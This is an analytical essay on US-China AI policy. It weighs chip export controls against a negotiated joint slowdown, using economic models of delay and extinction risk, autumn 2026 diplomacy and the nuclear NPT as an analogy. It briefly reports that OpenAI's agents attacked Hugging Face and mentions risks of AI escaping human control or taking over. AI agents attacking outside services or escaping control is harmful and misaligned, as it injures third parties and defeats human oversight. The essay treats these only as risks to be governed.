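Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Notes on a talk by Jones (Markus Academy, 2023) explain the basic model, in which a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use makes people richer but adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from what they consume.

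Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Continuing AI development is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because at that point a 1% risk of losing everything cancels out a 10% gain in consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, reaching that point takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, it can take only 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

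The answer therefore depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. It also changes if AI saves lives, because people may reasonably accept some risk of death to avoid a greater one. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

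#### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom concentrates on saved lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. Without it, he gives the average person alive today another 40 years. With it, people might live for 1,400. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it now raises average life expectancy when

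(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This doesn't mean people should accept a 97% risk, because they could wait for AI to become safer. When Bostrom includes safety progress, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. In many versions he would develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. That pause would be dangerous in a world with rivals, who could steal or copy the system.

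In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that very long delays can be justified when future generations count. The calculation also uses only averages. By that rule, it would be acceptable to kill 97 of every 100 people if the other three then lived for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would agree to that.

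Even so, delay harms people alive today, and that harm can be compared with Gan's estimates. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would need to cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost.

| Year of a joint pause | Fall in risk, 75% starting risk (points) | Fall in risk, 25% starting risk (points) |
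|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 22 |
| Second | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 0.9 |

If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the first two years of waiting are clearly worthwhile. With the lower starting risk, a third year is barely worthwhile. With the higher one, a fourth year would cut the risk by another 0.8 points, which is roughly break-even. The comparison overstates the deaths caused by waiting, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach people. It also understates the value of a long pause if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes. However, it relies on Gan's guess about the value of safety research. If researchers learned little during the pause, waiting would mean 62 million deaths a year for little reduction in risk.

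### Which harms could be reversed

Nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Exclusion could lead to either outcome if the rival has an unsafe takeoff, and pacing could do so through a secret project or a sudden restart. A dictatorship that used AI to replace its soldiers and officials might be almost as hard to undo.

Neither policy can erase knowledge of an efficient algorithm or recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can lift chip controls in a day, but the chip industry its rival built in response will remain.

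Most of the harm from an unnecessary pause is easier to repair. Companies could resume development, and most of the lost growth would come later. The main exception is the people who died waiting for a cure. Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, but a later government could still repeal the ban. It could also close an inspection agency, provided that member states had kept their own courts and police and the right to leave. Members might not be able to close an agency that controlled the only advanced AI and could use it against them.

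## Conditions that favour exclusion, pacing or both

A government can follow both policies at once, or use one to prepare for the other. The United States already talks to China about AI safety while restricting its access to chips. Amodei wants tighter restrictions and a slowdown that China eventually joins. Combining the two policies makes sense if exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach or keep, but it is self-defeating if exclusion makes the rival refuse.

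### What exclusion does to an agreement

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express adds that he wants stronger protection against model theft. The controls would give the United States room to slow down, and would also let it offer China better chips in return for restraint.

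Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how exclusion would affect the length of an agreement. In the main example, an agreement fails once a follower that broke out could catch up in less than 6.89 months. The follower approaches that point as its compute grows. Compute doubles every six months, so by the square-root rule the follower's own research speed doubles every year. Chip controls that cut this speed by a quarter would therefore extend the agreement by about five months. Doubling the follower's compute, perhaps as a reward for joining, would shorten it by six months.

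| What happens to the follower | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18.9 |
| Chip controls cut its research speed by a quarter | About 24 |
| Chip controls halve the growth of its research capacity | Beyond the planned 36 |
| It gets twice as much compute | About 13 |
| It copies half as much but does enough research to stay six months behind | 2.5 |

The first and last figures are Gan's, and the others extend the same reasoning. Exclusion could make an agreement last much longer or nearly rule one out, depending on how the rival responds. The United States has more time to notice a breakout if Chinese labs fall behind, but much less if they replace copying with their own research. ByteDance's refusal to distil and DeepSeek's move to Huawei's programming tools are small steps towards the second outcome.

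Chip controls also affect how much China would gain from a pause. Without them, China's compute would grow during the pause, so it could catch up faster afterwards. With strict controls, China would gain much less by waiting and would in effect be agreeing to stay behind. So the controls that would do most to make an agreement last would also give China the most reason to reject it. China could more easily accept slower growth in chips on both sides, but the United States would then have to limit its own data centres.

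Export controls can help inspectors too. A company that has to prove where its chips went keeps records that treaty inspectors could use, and the Chip Security Act would add location tracking. But the controls also encourage smuggling, and China may not want to declare smuggled chips to inspectors. If China learns to make advanced chips in large numbers, inspectors will need much more access to Chinese factories than they would now.

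### What the two governments did in autumn 2026

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day, pointing to the American lead. China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

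These Chinese replies attacked the attempt to contain China more than the idea of slowing down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Amodei's essay doesn't seem to offer an answer Beijing could accept.

But Beijing might have refused even without the controls. A column in The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in models and is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. A country that expects its position to improve has good reason to refuse a ceiling now. It might still accept one later, or accept one that left it free to catch up.

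China has also been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The column describes it as an intergovernmental body, founded on 29 July, that centres on open-source models and the Global South. The column also points to a commercial motive, since Chinese companies could win customers if American ones slowed down. An organisation that promotes open models is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on them, although it could help share AI's benefits with countries that accepted limits.

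#### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments made more progress on a narrower subject. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out chip controls. When Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later, they agreed to set up the incident line and established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

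Neither leader offered to slow down. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but that statement does not commit China to any particular pace of development.

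The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would help pacing more than the incident line would, because countries that want to limit dangerous capabilities first need similar ways of measuring them.

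Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. The next day, Bessent announced their agreement on human control of military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi urged joint work on AI's security risks.

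Trump's language changed a little over the autumn. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit he had also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks show some movement towards common safety rules, but none towards a slower pace.

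Since then Congress has moved further towards exclusion. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put the three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

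The autumn's events show that the two countries can cooperate on small matters while the United States tightens its controls. They are weaker evidence of whether exclusion prevents pacing, because neither president wanted to slow down. An American offer to slow down and relax some controls if China did the same would be a better test, but nobody has made one.

China may not give up much for chips. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese companies want the chips, but their government may care more about not depending on American chips.

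### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, combined denial, shared benefits and a promise of restraint. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised not to help others get them. All other members promised not to build them and to accept inspections. In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

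The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on denial is better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of building a bomb also held countries back. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's record on restraint, which the five nuclear powers it recognises had promised, is much worse. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, and all five still have their weapons.

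An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the new controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

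For AI, this distinction matters more than the treaty's details. The NPT didn't require the Soviet Union to accept a lower rank than the United States. An agreement that kept China permanently behind would look to Beijing much more like the Baruch Plan. A joint American and Chinese limit, with chip controls on countries that refused to join, would be closer to the NPT.

Hatz describes two proposals along these lines. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict key inputs to countries outside the group. "NPT+", an adaptation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and shared benefits. Such clubs tend to divide countries into those with the technology and those without it, a long-standing complaint about the NPT.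 China could use its new organisation to attract the countries left out.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

The NPT's bargain works partly because most power reactors run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb. Chips don't differ in this way. A data centre that runs a hospital's AI can also train a frontier model, so exporting chips to share the benefits would also give countries the means to break the agreement. Giving them access to finished models would be safer, though they would then depend on whoever ran the models.

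Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of model weights that anyone can copy and use. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do, but governments still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

The NPT is least helpful as a precedent on timing. France and China, two of the five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. An AI agreement that took that long to bring in a leading power would be useless if takeoff lasted 18 months.

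Cooperation could start with less than a treaty. Hatz cites Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. By that reasoning, the incident line should be the easiest part of the new dialogue. Exchanging test methods will be harder, and joint work on training safer models harder still.

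### Which conditions favour which policy

#### How hard alignment is

If researchers can align AI fairly easily, the main question is who gets it and what they do with it, which helps the case for exclusion. If alignment is so hard that nobody can control superintelligence, it matters little who builds it, and only a universal halt would protect anyone.

If alignment is moderately hard, a year or two of extra research might be enough. The country that is ahead could use its lead to do that research alone, or the two countries could pause together. Pacing can be worthwhile even if alignment is easy, because a very fast takeoff would leave little time to prepare for misuse or to calm a crisis between rivals. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so evidence about its difficulty, including evidence from each other's accidents, should be very valuable to both governments.

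#### How fast takeoff is

A fast takeoff makes an agreement more valuable but harder to arrange. It also weakens exclusion, because chip controls take months or years to have their full effect. A government that waits for takeoff to begin before starting either policy will probably be too late. Monitoring devices also take time to develop, so governments that want the option of pacing would need to start building them before deciding whether to use them.

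If takeoff is several years away, a government loses less by negotiating first, since neither side can win in the meantime. Long-lasting exclusion also becomes less attractive, because the rival has time to build its own chip industry. A government that expects takeoff next year has much less reason to worry about how its controls will affect Chinese chip production in 2035.

#### How large the lead is

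If the leader is barely ahead, neither country may have time to respond to a breakout, and the leader can't safely pause alone. If it is far ahead, it can slow down by itself and has little reason to bargain. An agreement seems most likely in between, when the leader would have time to react but still fears that the follower will catch up.

The current lead may be close to the lower limit, because the shortest estimates of China's catch-up time are barely above the 6.89 months in Gan's main example. Modest exclusion could therefore help make an agreement possible, provided it didn't push Chinese labs into more independent research. Cheaper monitoring would also help, without leaving China worse off.

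#### How well each side can check compliance

Exclusion needs less cooperation from the rival than pacing does, so poor monitoring favours it. But it still requires customs officers to find smuggled chips and cloud companies to know who is renting theirs. If inspectors could reliably verify what a data centre was doing, the United States could let Chinese companies use advanced chips there for ordinary work but not for frontier training. Better monitoring would therefore make exclusion more precise and pacing safer.

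#### What each government fears

The other conditions matter only if governments believe they hold. Frudd quotes Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Someone who holds this view will prefer exclusion however hard alignment turns out to be. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a policy that only holds back Chinese AI would not have prevented that attack.

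In Roussel and colleagues' model, these fears also determine whether a wider gap calms the race or leads the follower to sprint. Washington now talks mainly about winning, and Beijing about human control and American containment. A serious accident in either country could change this quickly. Governments could more easily act on that shift if they already had working channels, common tests and some monitoring equipment.

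### Three ways to order the policies

#### Exclude, then negotiate

The United States could spend a year or two widening its lead and then offer China an agreement. It would then have more time to respond to a breakout and more to offer in return for restraint. China would be most likely to accept if it had fallen further behind and still depended on following American labs.

This plan fails if takeoff begins before the talks do, or if China uses those years to become self-sufficient, as the Soviet Union did in nuclear weapons within three years of the Baruch Plan. A growing lead could also persuade American leaders that they no longer need an agreement. Trump already cites the American lead as a reason not to slow down. The plan would be more credible if the government announced what would trigger negotiations, such as a given lead or level of AI capability.

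#### Negotiate, then relax the controls

The two governments could instead agree on limits first, with the United States easing its chip controls as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. The 2025 deal, under which each country suspended some of its export restrictions, is a precedent, but only a partial one because it concerned trade and each side could quickly reverse its part.

Chips are harder to take back. If China received a large shipment and then left the agreement, it would keep the chips, and each doubling of its compute would leave the United States less time to respond. Renting China computing power in data centres that both sides monitored would be safer, because the United States could end that access if China broke the agreement. The November rule could help even though its purpose is exclusion, because BIS can license particular operators to serve Chinese companies.

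The plan fails if China doesn't value the chips enough, or if it can't trust the United States to deliver them because US chip rules change so often. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the president won't be able to offer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. In VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center expects the new Congress to bring Beijing more uncertainty, though she thinks White House decisions will remain influential. A law that let the president relax specific controls once inspectors had confirmed specific steps would make an American promise more believable.

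#### Do both at once

The United States could tighten its controls while negotiating, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. It would then lose no ground if the talks failed. China could do the same with its proposed controls on AI exports, so both sides would have something to give up.

One risk is that each new restriction convinces China that the talks are a cover for containment. Another is that the talks continue but cover only subjects that don't require either side to give up any capability. So far the second has been the bigger problem, since a country can run an incident hotline and keep humans in military decisions while developing AI as fast as it likes.

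The plan could also fail because of disagreements within a government. The Straits Times reports that Bessent described, and later played down, differences between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. Bessent leads the AI talks with China, while Lutnick's department writes the chip rules. If the departments don't coordinate, one could restrict what the other is offering.

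For this approach to work, Washington would need to separate the controls it might lift from those it would keep. It could keep measures against theft and military use regardless of what China agreed to, and ease limits on rented computing as China's compliance improved. Beijing would then have a reason to accept a slowdown even while other controls remained. But American officials would have to accept China moving closer to the frontier, and they currently say they want to stay ahead.
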